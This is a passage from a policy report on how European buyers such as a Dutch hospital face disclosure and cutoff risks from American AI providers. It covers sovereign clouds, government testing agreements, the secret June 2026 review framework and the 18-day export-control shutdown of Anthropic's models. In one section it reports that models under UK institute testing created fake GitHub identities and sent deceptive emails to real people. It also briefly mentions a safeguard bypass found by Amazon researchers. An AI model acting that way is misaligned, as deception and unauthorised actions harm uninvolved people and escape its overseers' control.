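Disconnected clouds take this furthest. The customer, or a local contractor with security clearance, runs the equipment in its own building with no link to the seller's network. Google has sold its Gemini models in this form since 2025, so a buyer no longer has to choose an open-weight model to keep prompts away from the developer. The seller can't hand over prompts it never receives or shut down a machine it can't reach, though Meinhardt and colleagues mention doubts about how isolated some of these systems are. This option is expensive because the customer pays for its own hardware and specialists. New models also arrive late. After a cutoff,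 the last model delivered might keep working as long as its licence and the hardware allowed, while other customers moved on to better ones.

| Product | Stops disclosure? | Stops a cutoff? | What the customer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional storage | No | No | Very little |
| Customer-held keys | For stored files | No | AI functions that need readable text |
| Confidential computing | Mostly, even during use | No | Money, some flexibility |
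| Microsoft's promises and Swiss code | No | Might delay or shorten it | Nothing |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Makes it harder | Delays it | Some services |
| Partner-run cloud | Mostly, for warrants | Delays it | Money, possibly newer services |
| Disconnected cloud | Almost entirely | Delays it longest | Money, the newest models |

None of these products ensures permanent access to the best American models. Most protect better against disclosure of data than against a cutoff, because encryption and separate ownership can keep data from a company, but no contract can make that company deliver next year's model against its own government's orders. The model's developer and the cloud provider are also often different companies, so an order to the developer could cut off a hospital even if its cloud is isolated. The American order of June 2026 restricted two models, not the clouds that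 hosted them.

The hospital's choice still depends on price. If it thinks the chance of a cutoff is 2%, its remaining risks cost it €30,000 a year, so a partner-run service that costs €60,000 more is a bad buy. If it thinks the chance is 10%, the American model with a backup leaves it with €50,000 a year in expected losses and backup costs, so the sovereign service is still slightly too expensive. A defence ministry would value its secrets far more highly and could easily choose the sovereign service.

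### American parts in European services

A European-owned service can still depend on American suppliers. The industrial AI cloud that Deutsche Telekom launched with Nvidia in late 2025 runs on Nvidia's hardware, as do most services that rent out computing power for AI. The EU bill leaves hardware out of its criteria, so even a level 4 cloud could run on American chips. The Commission had little choice, because Europe has no comparable chip and a rule that covered hardware would have left public bodies with almost no AI services to buy.

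Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that many sovereignty products rearrange dependence rather than remove it. That is fair, but some arrangements are much better than others. An American company can stop a hosted model within minutes. If Washington stopped chip exports to Europe, the chips already in European data centres would keep working, and the damage would build over years as demand grew and machines wore out. Kazakhstan faced a similar problem when American export controls delayed its first supercomputer. Ownership rules can make a loss gradual instead of sudden, which gives a hospital time to find another supplier.

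### Security or protectionism

The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, has said the aim is to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical digital infrastructure. European officials argue that their only option is to choose suppliers for their own offices based on ownership, because they cannot repeal the CLOUD Act or American sanctions law, and Washington has declined to give the EU a guarantee.

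American business groups call this discrimination. The technology lobby CCIA does so in the headline of its statement, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026). Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Heiber (2026) argues in *Sovereignty Shouldn't Mean Exclusion* that Europe should judge companies by their security rather than their nationality. He points out that the Pentagon trusts European-owned suppliers with some of its most sensitive work. For example, Leonardo DRS is the only developer of key components for the navy's ballistic missile submarines, and Airbus is helping to build 42 military communications satellites.

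Heiber's examples show that a country can rely on foreign-owned companies without disaster, but they also support the other side's case. The US government judges contractors partly by who owns them, much as level 2 of the EU bill would, and requires foreign-owned ones to limit their parents' influence before they may handle classified work. Heiber could fairly reply that the US lets such companies qualify if they adopt these safeguards, while levels 3 and 4 would exclude an American-owned company whatever safeguards it adopted.

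The two sides also disagree about what counts as security. A well-run American cloud may keep out criminals better than a smaller European one, and an official who worries mostly about ransomware has good reason to prefer it. But technical skill does not help against a lawful order from the provider's own government, and the provider's nationality is relevant to assessing that threat.

European companies want the business the rules would bring them. Connect Europe (2026), which represents large telecoms operators, welcomed the bill and asked for "market opportunities for European providers". It also wanted the sovereignty requirements to be "proportionate", perhaps because some telecoms companies sell services built on American technology and would suffer if software rules became too strict.

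The bill mixes the two motives. The Commission bases it partly on the EU's power to support industrial competitiveness. To be approved at level 3, a foreign country must, among other conditions, keep its market open to European clouds and give them equal access to public contracts, neither of which concerns disclosure or cutoffs. Chavez's test classes a requirement as industrial policy if American services still fail it after Europe has received binding assurances. Even with every guarantee Chavez proposes that Congress give Europe, American companies would be shut out of level 3 if Washington favoured American clouds in public contracts.

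## Company documents: what AI developers have agreed with governments

A foreign hospital that wants to know what its AI provider has promised the US government has to piece the answer together from press releases, an executive order, privacy policies and a few published lines of a defence contract. Some of these documents cover model testing, others users' data or military work.

### Testing agreements in the United States

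OpenAI and Anthropic signed first, in August 2024. Feiner reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic will share their models with the US government* that the companies would give the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) access to major new models before release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies, according to a release quoted on longform.social.

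Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Experts from other agencies can take part in the testing, some of which can happen in classified facilities. CAISI also renegotiated the 2024 agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

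Developers often give CAISI a version of the model that ordinary customers don't get, with its safeguards reduced or removed, because testers can't find out what information a model can provide about nerve agents if its safeguards block the answers. Testers don't necessarily need the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), because they can send questions to a model that stays on the developer's servers. NIST's release doesn't mention weights or customers' data, so outsiders can't tell from it whether CAISI ever holds a copy of a model.

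Stolen weights would be a serious loss for the developer, but they don't include a record of customers' conversations. The developer may have trained the model on some users' chats, and models can occasionally reproduce passages from their training data. OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on business customers' data by default, so this should be a bigger concern for private users than for the Dutch hospital.

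Before release, a model also has few outside users whose conversations a company could hand over. But the agreements also cover assessment after release and "information-sharing", and NIST doesn't define what information that includes. A company might, for example, pass on reports about users who tried to misuse a model.

Foreign customers can benefit from the testing. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user. An attacker could have used them to take over a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. The account is the company's own, but it is specific. There seems to be no published case in which CAISI's testing exposed a foreign customer's data.

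CAISI's standing has weakened since. The White House gave it no role in the June 2026 order, and it was told to take down its May announcement soon after publication, according to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Test results that only the government can read give foreign buyers little reassurance.

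### Testing in Britain and the EU

Developers also work with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has no legal power to make them do so. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. Two months earlier, in *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic had promised the US government closer collaboration on pre-release testing and information sharing. British officials therefore had reason to worry that they were losing access while the US government was gaining it.

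Testing can also harm people who are not involved in it. In July 2026 the UK institute gave models internet access and turned off important cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). They created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. A similar accident could affect a foreign hospital that is not a customer of either company.

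The EU relies on law rather than voluntary cooperation. Under the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models. It can also evaluate a model through an interface or, where necessary, with access to source code. The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. These enforcement powers began to apply in August 2026. The Act doesn't require developers to get the AI Office's approval before releasing a model.

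The rules also cover the French developer Mistral, so the Dutch hospital couldn't avoid government testing by buying a European model. If it objects to American testing but not to the EU's, it presumably objects to the American government.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a separate process led by security agencies and the Treasury. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

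A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

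Under the order, the 30 days run until release to the trusted partners, although several news reports described them as running until public release. A foreign hospital that is not a trusted partner therefore has to wait through a second period, and the order sets no limit on its length.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found no substantive difference between the order Trump declined to sign in May and the one he signed in June, apart from the cut from 90 days to 30. Companies had pushed for only 14 days, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026). According to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, the administration also considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea.

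The order calls for "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and non-disclosure. These rules mainly protect the developer. The order does not mention model weights or user data, and under its final section no one has a right to enforce it in court. A developer might still have rights under a separate agreement with the government, but a foreign customer probably would not.

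The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), points out that the NSA, an intelligence agency, makes the final decision instead of a civilian body. Measuring how well a model can hack doesn't give the NSA anyone's conversations, but the agency also runs much of the surveillance under Section 702, so a customer who remembers the 2013 Snowden disclosures may assume that the two jobs are connected.

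A better reason for concern is that the NSA breaks into foreign networks as part of its work. It could get a model that is very good at finding software flaws, and get it at least a month before most foreign defenders. The order left the rules on "use" to the agencies, and those rules determine whether the NSA may use the model for its own operations during that month.

### Voluntary or not

The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing. This does not amount to a ban on licensing, because the order also leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export-control law to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

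On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes from these events that the process is "voluntary" in name only. The Center is a liberal think tank that often criticizes Trump, but the facts support much of its argument, and Chavez had already expressed the same suspicion.

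Even before June, AI developers saw partnership with the government as a way to avoid harsher measures, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (May 2026).

A delay like GPT-5.6's would cost most foreign customers little. In the earlier example, which uses invented figures, losing the American model for 30 days would cost the Dutch hospital about €8,200. A delayed launch would cost less because the hospital could keep using the previous version. The delay would matter more if it made the hospital think a cutoff was more likely.

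### A framework nobody can read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework in early August 2026, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through it with companies on 4 August but did not publish it. Outsiders know about it mostly from people who attended or heard about the meetings.

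Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national-security risk, but does not clearly define either condition. The models would stay in high-security environments during the review, with detailed logs of who used them. That could mean the government receives a copy of the weights, or the developer isolates the model on its own machines. "Employees", which Nolan takes to include the developer's own staff, would have limited access.

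The framework doesn't cover open-weight models and explicitly says it doesn't restrict them once released. A foreign customer who dislikes the review can avoid it by using an open-weight model, even an American one. The largest Chinese developers release many of their models as open weights. A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that the framework depended on companies wanting to be in the US government's "good graces", which China does not care about.

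Nolan reports that some smaller developers fear the review will attract customers to closed models by making them look "government-approved". These developers have an interest in complaining and may be thinking mainly of American buyers, but their fear suggests that the same review could raise sales in one country and lower them in another.

The White House had not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to give a non-profit group key documents, despite a September agreement that followed a public records lawsuit. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments. If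 it does, a company's commitment to the US government could prevent British or European officials from checking the same model.

### Who gets early access

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for using its Mythos model to find software flaws before attackers do. It was initially restricted to Americans, which frustrated Kerry's diplomats. Davis Wright Tremaine writes that the first participants, a small group of critical infrastructure companies, reportedly found thousands of vulnerabilities in widely used software.

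Foreign users of that software benefit once its makers fix the flaws. But a Dutch bank that had written its own payment system couldn't use Mythos to check it, while an American bank in the programme could. Being left out made the Dutch bank less well prepared for attackers who might soon have a similar model, though it didn't expose the bank's data or cut off a service it already had.

Anthropic kept the approach for later models. According to its documentation, Mythos 5 is limited to a small number of "trusted partners", starting with the Glasswing group. Mythos 5.1 is open to vetted people and organisations, and its abilities also power a security product available to all of Anthropic's enterprise customers. The hospital could therefore get some of the benefit without the US government or Anthropic choosing it as a partner.

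The June order may widen the gap in access between Americans and foreigners. It directs CISA to help American operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get access to covered models where appropriate. Foreign hospitals have no equivalent promise, and Axios reported in August that it was unclear whether even foreign governments could become trusted partners. Developers may also face political risks when they choose foreign partners. According to one disputed account in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Anthropic provoked the June export-control order by sharing a powerful model with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission.

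*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the order's exclusive preview for the US government as part of a wider shift towards national-security officials deciding who may use the best models. That seems right about the direction, although developers have so far chosen most of the partners themselves.

### What companies disclose about their users

OpenAI's published policy requires a subpoena or similar order before the company gives American authorities basic account details, and a warrant or equivalent before it gives them the content of conversations. *Forbes* reported that OpenAI received 71 government requests in the second half of 2024 and disclosed information from 132 accounts. ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users that December, so the disclosures covered fewer than one account in two million. Usage has grown greatly since then, and requests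 probably have too.

OpenAI sends far more information without a government request than in response to one. American law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports on to police, including police abroad. *Wired* reported that OpenAI made 75,027 such reports in the first half of 2025. Most customers presumably support this reporting, and it poses little risk to a hospital. But it means a count of government requests covers only a small part of what a provider tells the authorities.

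OpenAI also refers some users to the police. It said in August 2025 that human reviewers examine conversations in which a user appears to be planning to hurt others, and that the company may contact the police if the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It was not then referring cases of self-harm. OpenAI did not say which country's police it would contact about a user abroad.

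The question of when AI companies should report users to police became urgent after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account in June 2025. Its staff had considered telling Canadian police but decided the case didn't meet the threshold. After the shooting, Canadian ministers summoned the company to explain why it hadn't told police. OpenAI promised to refer more cases and to set up direct contact with Canadian police.

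The Canadian government was angry that an American company had disclosed too little, and had wanted a report made to Canadian police. The case shows that a foreign government can object when an American provider withholds information as well as when it discloses it. Users may feel differently from ministers. A doctor who describes a violent patient, for example, might be alarmed to learn that reviewers in another country could read the conversation.

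Safety measures can also increase the amount of data a government can obtain. Users of Claude Fable 5 have to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* by the blogger thezvi. Anthropic presumably wants time to detect misuse, but a government with a warrant could obtain the conversations during that time. This is a more direct conflict between safety and foreign customers' privacy than anything in the published testing agreements.

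### The order to keep deleted chats

A court can make a company keep data longer even when no government wants it. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and on 13 May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The newspaper wanted to preserve possible evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced its articles.

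A user in Amsterdam who deleted a chat that June could therefore no longer assume it would disappear within OpenAI's usual 30 days, even though European law gives people a right to have personal data erased. OpenAI said it had to comply but that the demand did not meet its privacy standards, and it challenged the order. Its obligation to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, although it still had to keep some of the data it had already saved.

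The order didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or business customers who used OpenAI's API under an agreement that the company would keep no data. It wouldn't have applied to the Dutch hospital if the hospital had bought one of these services, but it would have applied to a small medical practice on the cheaper Team plan.

The newspapers later won access to a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that access in January 2026. The data went to the newspapers' lawyers and experts under confidentiality rules, and the US government received none of it. But the order temporarily increased foreign users' exposure to warrants.

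### The Pentagon's terms

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When it refused to back down, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a "supply chain risk", a designation meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of military systems. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California blocked the government's measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend a related designation.

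Anthropic's position offered foreigners little protection from surveillance. In a statement on 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to mass surveillance inside the United States but supported lawful foreign intelligence work. Published exceptions to the company's usage policy already allowed selected government agencies to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis. If one of those agencies had legally intercepted a Dutch official's emails, Anthropic's rules would generally have let it use Claude to read them.

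OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the breakdown and published parts of the contract. The first version ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of the private information of "U.S. persons". After critics called this too weak, OpenAI and the Pentagon added that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". They also specified that the ban covers tracking Americans with personal data bought from commercial sellers.

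In American surveillance law, "U.S. persons" are mainly citizens, permanent residents and American companies. The limit, like President Obama's reassurance in 2013, was written for Americans, and whether it protects someone depends largely on their legal status. It protects a Dutch engineer with a green card in Boston, but probably not a Dutch tourist there, and certainly not a patient in Rotterdam.

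Another term may matter more to foreigners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Pentagon had confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a further change to the contract. As long as that holds, the NSA, the agency most likely to read foreign communications, will not use OpenAI's models under this contract. But OpenAI and the Pentagon can change the contract without consulting foreign customers, and perhaps without announcing it.

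Neither company's published terms give the Pentagon access to other customers' conversations. The armed forces use the model on data they already have. The hospital's prompts do not become easier to obtain when its provider also serves the Pentagon. However, a good model could make surveillance easier by reading intercepted messages that analysts have no time to read. That would affect foreigners whichever provider they use, so leaving OpenAI would not protect them.

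### What a foreign customer is exposed to

Custody of the customer's data matters far more than how closely a company works with the government.

| Commitment | Exposure of customer data | Risk of delay or cutoff | Unclear from the published terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing | Little or none before release | Low by itself | Weights, scope of information-sharing |
| June 2026 framework | No stated access | Delay, possibly open-ended | Most of its terms |
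| EU AI Office powers | Not their purpose | The Commission can order withdrawal | How it will use them |
| Answering legal orders | Direct | None | Secret intelligence demands |
| Referrals to police | Direct, for flagged users | The user may lose the account | Which country's police |
| Pentagon contracts | No stated access | None by itself | Unpublished clauses and later changes |

Refusing the government also carries risks. Anthropic's customers abroad could admire its stand against the Pentagon and still worry that a long fight with Washington makes another punishment more likely. OpenAI's customers have less reason to fear that, but more reason to wonder what the company has agreed to in private. A buyer can't tell from the documents which risk is greater.

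OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each reduce the uncertainty with little effort by publishing a clause stating that government testers receive no customer prompts, files or account details. They could also say whether testers ever receive model weights. Such a clause wouldn't stop a warrant or a directive under Section 702, but it would let the hospital judge testing separately from surveillance. The hospital can't do that with confidence while the government keeps the framework secret.

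## Case study: the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. By Friday evening no customer anywhere could use either model, because the US Commerce Department had barred foreigners from both. This is the closest thing so far to an experiment on how foreign customers respond when the US government cuts off an AI model, though it is a poor one for several reasons, including that Americans lost access too.

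### From release to shutdown

Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and was released to the general public. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and only Anthropic's Project Glasswing partners could use it.

According to one unnamed Axios source, cited in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*, officials contacted Anthropic at 1 p.m. Washington time on 12 June and cited a national-security threat without giving details. They gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw the models or face licensing restrictions. The letter imposing the restrictions arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire Not Peace Treaty* treats the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to obey the order. But if the Axios source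 is right, that deadline had passed almost three hours before the letter arrived, and the order then took effect at once.

The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. It threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, according to the Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Dawn, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, though its older models kept working.

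| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public, worldwide | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June, evening | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations, including their foreign staff |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Access restored, with talks under way to add more partners |

The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Americans regained access to Mythos first. The organisations approved for access on 26 June operate and defend American critical infrastructure, and Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still working with the government to extend access to other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones.

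### The government's reason and Anthropic's reply

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable's safeguards against helping with hacking. Amazon owns a stake in Anthropic and resells its models (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*), so it had little commercial reason to exaggerate.

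Anthropic answered that the technique was narrow and had exposed nothing that needed a model as strong as Mythos. In its own tests, several weaker models produced the same results, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, Chinese spies could still get the same results from a Chinese developer's model after the order. Anthropic has a stake in the dispute, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting it. The administration complained that the company had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

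Before releasing Fable, Anthropic worked for weeks with the US government and the UK AI Security Institute to test the model's safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had approved the launch. Three days later the government stopped it. Foreign buyers therefore can't assume that a model will remain available because it passed safety tests.

The order was also far broader than the reason given for it. One of the two powers Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner, including the Dutch hospital's doctors. Mayer Brown calls this "without precedent", though it accepts that the risk of diversion had some factual basis. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside. Rep. Liccardo's office warned in a letter to Lutnick dated 18 June, *Recent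 Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), that an action against a single model raised questions for the whole American AI industry.

### The terms of the return

The 26 June letter credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and let Lutnick change the list of approved organisations "at any time". Four days later he wrote that, given his department's current assessment of the risks, "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

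In return, according to the journalists Frenkel and Swanson, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in its models, work with the government on protocols and standards for these two models and future ones, and tell the government about malicious activity. The department kept the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed, which gives it considerable discretion. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce".

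For foreign customers, the promise to report malicious activity matters most. The accounts of the letter do not specify whether Anthropic must identify the users involved, or whether it would report a Dutch user to Dutch authorities as well. But using its power to cut customers off helped the government obtain a promise of information.

Anthropic published a longer list of commitments the same day. It promised the government "expanded early access" to important new models and their safeguards, its own engineers to work alongside government testers, and a large allocation of computing power for government research. It also promised to notify officials of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to show them its reports on attackers before publishing them. Some of this work was already under way, so not every item was a concession made in exchange for the models' return.

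Anthropic's promise to take part in a US clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which the executive order of 2 June set up, could cause trouble in the EU. The EU's cloud bill would exclude foreign-controlled providers whose home country obliges them to report unexploited flaws. Participation is formally voluntary, but an auditor might question how voluntary it is because Anthropic made the promise on the day the government lifted an order against it.

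When customers regained access, the models had a new filter that Anthropic had trained to block the reported technique. It did so more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. CAISI, part of the department that had ordered the shutdown, tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found both extraordinarily strong.

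### Rivals under the same government

A customer who left Anthropic for OpenAI would still have faced the problem, because the administration had not yet approved the broad launch of GPT-5.6 when Lutnick allowed some Americans to use Mythos again. Axios reported that OpenAI called such reviews unsustainable.

So the government did get OpenAI to stage its release, though by request and not by a formal order. OpenAI's customers had to wait for a new model, while Anthropic's lost access to models they already had. Both cases make any American frontier model look less dependable on its release date. If the hospital chose on the basis of that worry, it would have to consider foreign developers or open-weight models, or stay one version behind.

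### The prosecutor's email

Before June 2026, Europeans who worried about losing access to American technology usually cited Karim Khan, the International Criminal Court prosecutor who lost his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions in February 2025. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

Microsoft later corrected its testimony to the British Parliament that the court itself had decided to disconnect him. If the company had threatened to withdraw its whole service, as reporting indicated, the court did disconnect him, but under pressure. The original testimony may have been narrowly accurate, but it was a bad answer to give lawmakers who wanted to know whether a provider would protect its customers. Anyone who noticed the correction has reason to discount the next assurance.

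| | International Criminal Court, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Sanctions | Export controls |
| Who the government aimed at | A named official | Every foreign national |
| What stopped | An email account | Two new models |
| How long | No end date | 18 days |
| Substitute at hand | Another email provider | Anthropic's older models |

In October 2025 the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the International Criminal Court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. The court is a small customer and a very unusual one, since the US government had openly set out to punish it. The US later also sanctioned several of its judges, and one of them, Nicolas Guillou, told *Le Monde* that American companies had closed his accounts.

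The court's departure is roughly what the buyer's rule predicts. The court could consider another cutoff close to certain, and office software has decent substitutes. A Dutch hospital has done nothing to make itself a target, and its best substitute for the American model may be noticeably worse. The court's decision is therefore better evidence of what sanctioned institutions will do than of what hospitals will do.

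### What allies asked for

Foreign governments could respond to the June order by trying either to stop depending on American models or to secure continued access to them. Much of what they did suggests they were trying to secure access.

Axios reported that losing the models had weakened allies' cyber defences. That complaint is about losing a product rather than about having trusted it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Lutnick were due at the G7 meetings in Évian, France, the following week. The G7 discussed a channel through which trusted partners could keep access, and Austria suggested a hosting arrangement. Neither idea would replace American AI. Hosting might not have helped in June, because the order applied according to the user's nationality rather than the computer's location.

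The European Commission had been pursuing both courses at once, with Viola's request for guaranteed supplies and its bill on sovereign clouds. It published the bill nine days before the order, so the bill can't be a reaction to it. Canada's policy also predates the order. Its prime minister, Mark Carney, had warned at Davos in January 2026 that great powers were turning economic integration into a weapon, and his government had signed an agreement with the Canadian developer Cohere in August 2025. The order gave such governments a vivid example to support a policy they already had.

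A government that means to leave later would probably also ask for access now, because without a good alternative it has to secure supplies for the next few years. The requests therefore show how dependent the allies felt in the summer of 2026, but they are weaker evidence of how dependent they intend to remain.

### Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic had much to lose abroad. Nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States in September 2025, according to Malay Mail (2025). Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), citing the company's listing documents, reports that about a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States.

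Anthropic's prospectus lists the June order as a business risk. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes its warning that similar actions could cause "significant reputational harm", including among customers. The prospectus also mentions "material revenue losses", but in reference to the government's actions in February, during the dispute over the Pentagon's terms. Companies about to sell shares list as many risks as they can, because investors may sue over one they left out. The warning is evidence that Anthropic thinks foreign customers could react badly, but it doesn't show that they did.

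Revenue kept growing after the order, but much more slowly.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.73bn | |
| Second | $11.56bn | 144% |
| Third | $16.96bn | 47% |

The first two figures are from the S-1, the registration document that Anthropic filed in October, and the third is from Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile. Sales lost during the shutdown do not explain the third-quarter slowdown, because the models were offline for the last 18 days of the second quarter, when growth was extraordinary. Those lost sales would have reduced the second-quarter figure. The order could have slowed third-quarter growth only by causing a lasting loss of confidence.

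The weak quarter has several other possible explanations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes it to unpopular Claude models and stronger competition from OpenAI, and mentions a possible seasonal dip. He also points to Fable's 30-day data-retention rule. Anthropic acknowledged in June that the rule "carries real costs for us with customers", but defended it as a way to study and block jailbreaks. If he is right, a safety measure lost Anthropic some business by increasing the data it holds, and customers may have minded that more than the shutdown. However, some of those customers were presumably American and could have objected for reasons unrelated to any government.

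A considerable foreign reaction could also be invisible in total revenue. If foreign customers still supplied a third of revenue in the third quarter, about $5.7 billion, and this was a tenth less than they would have spent without the order, Anthropic would have lost about $630 million. Its quarterly growth would have been 52% without the order instead of 47%. That five-point difference would be impossible to detect because the company's growth rate had just dropped by almost 100 percentage points.

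Splitting the third-quarter figures by country would help, but only to a limited extent, because no group of customers escaped the shock on 12 June. American customers lost Fable for exactly as long as Dutch ones, though they could interpret the loss differently. An American could see a dispute between a company and its regulator, while a Dutch doctor could see an order that named foreigners as the danger. A gap between American and foreign growth would reflect both that difference and anything else that changed in each market that summer. It might also be harder to tell where the final customers were for sales through Amazon, Google and other partners, which made up about 47% of the total in 2025.

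### Mistral and public purchasing

If European buyers turned against American AI, the French company Mistral should have been among the first to benefit. But Mistral was already growing quickly before the order. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, became its largest shareholder in September 2025, the bank HSBC signed a multi-year agreement that December, and the French armed forces ministry announced a framework contract in January 2026. New contracts since June therefore have to be compared with that earlier growth. Large organisations also often negotiate for months, so some deals announced that summer must have been in preparation before Fable existed.

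A contract would be good evidence if the buyer had been about to choose an American model, changed its mind after 12 June and cited the order as its reason. Price, language or a wish to support a European company could explain most other contracts. A fall in Anthropic's foreign sales would also be hard to interpret, because customers who left for OpenAI would still be using a provider under American jurisdiction.

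Public purchasing moves too slowly for the order to have had much effect on it by December 2026. Schleswig-Holstein's email migration and S3NS's French qualification both came before the order, and the EU's cloud bill was not yet law. If the order does affect purchasing, it will probably be through how strictly the Parliament and member states write the bill's final rules, because it gives supporters of strict rules an argument they did not have in May.

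### Eighteen days from the hospital's side

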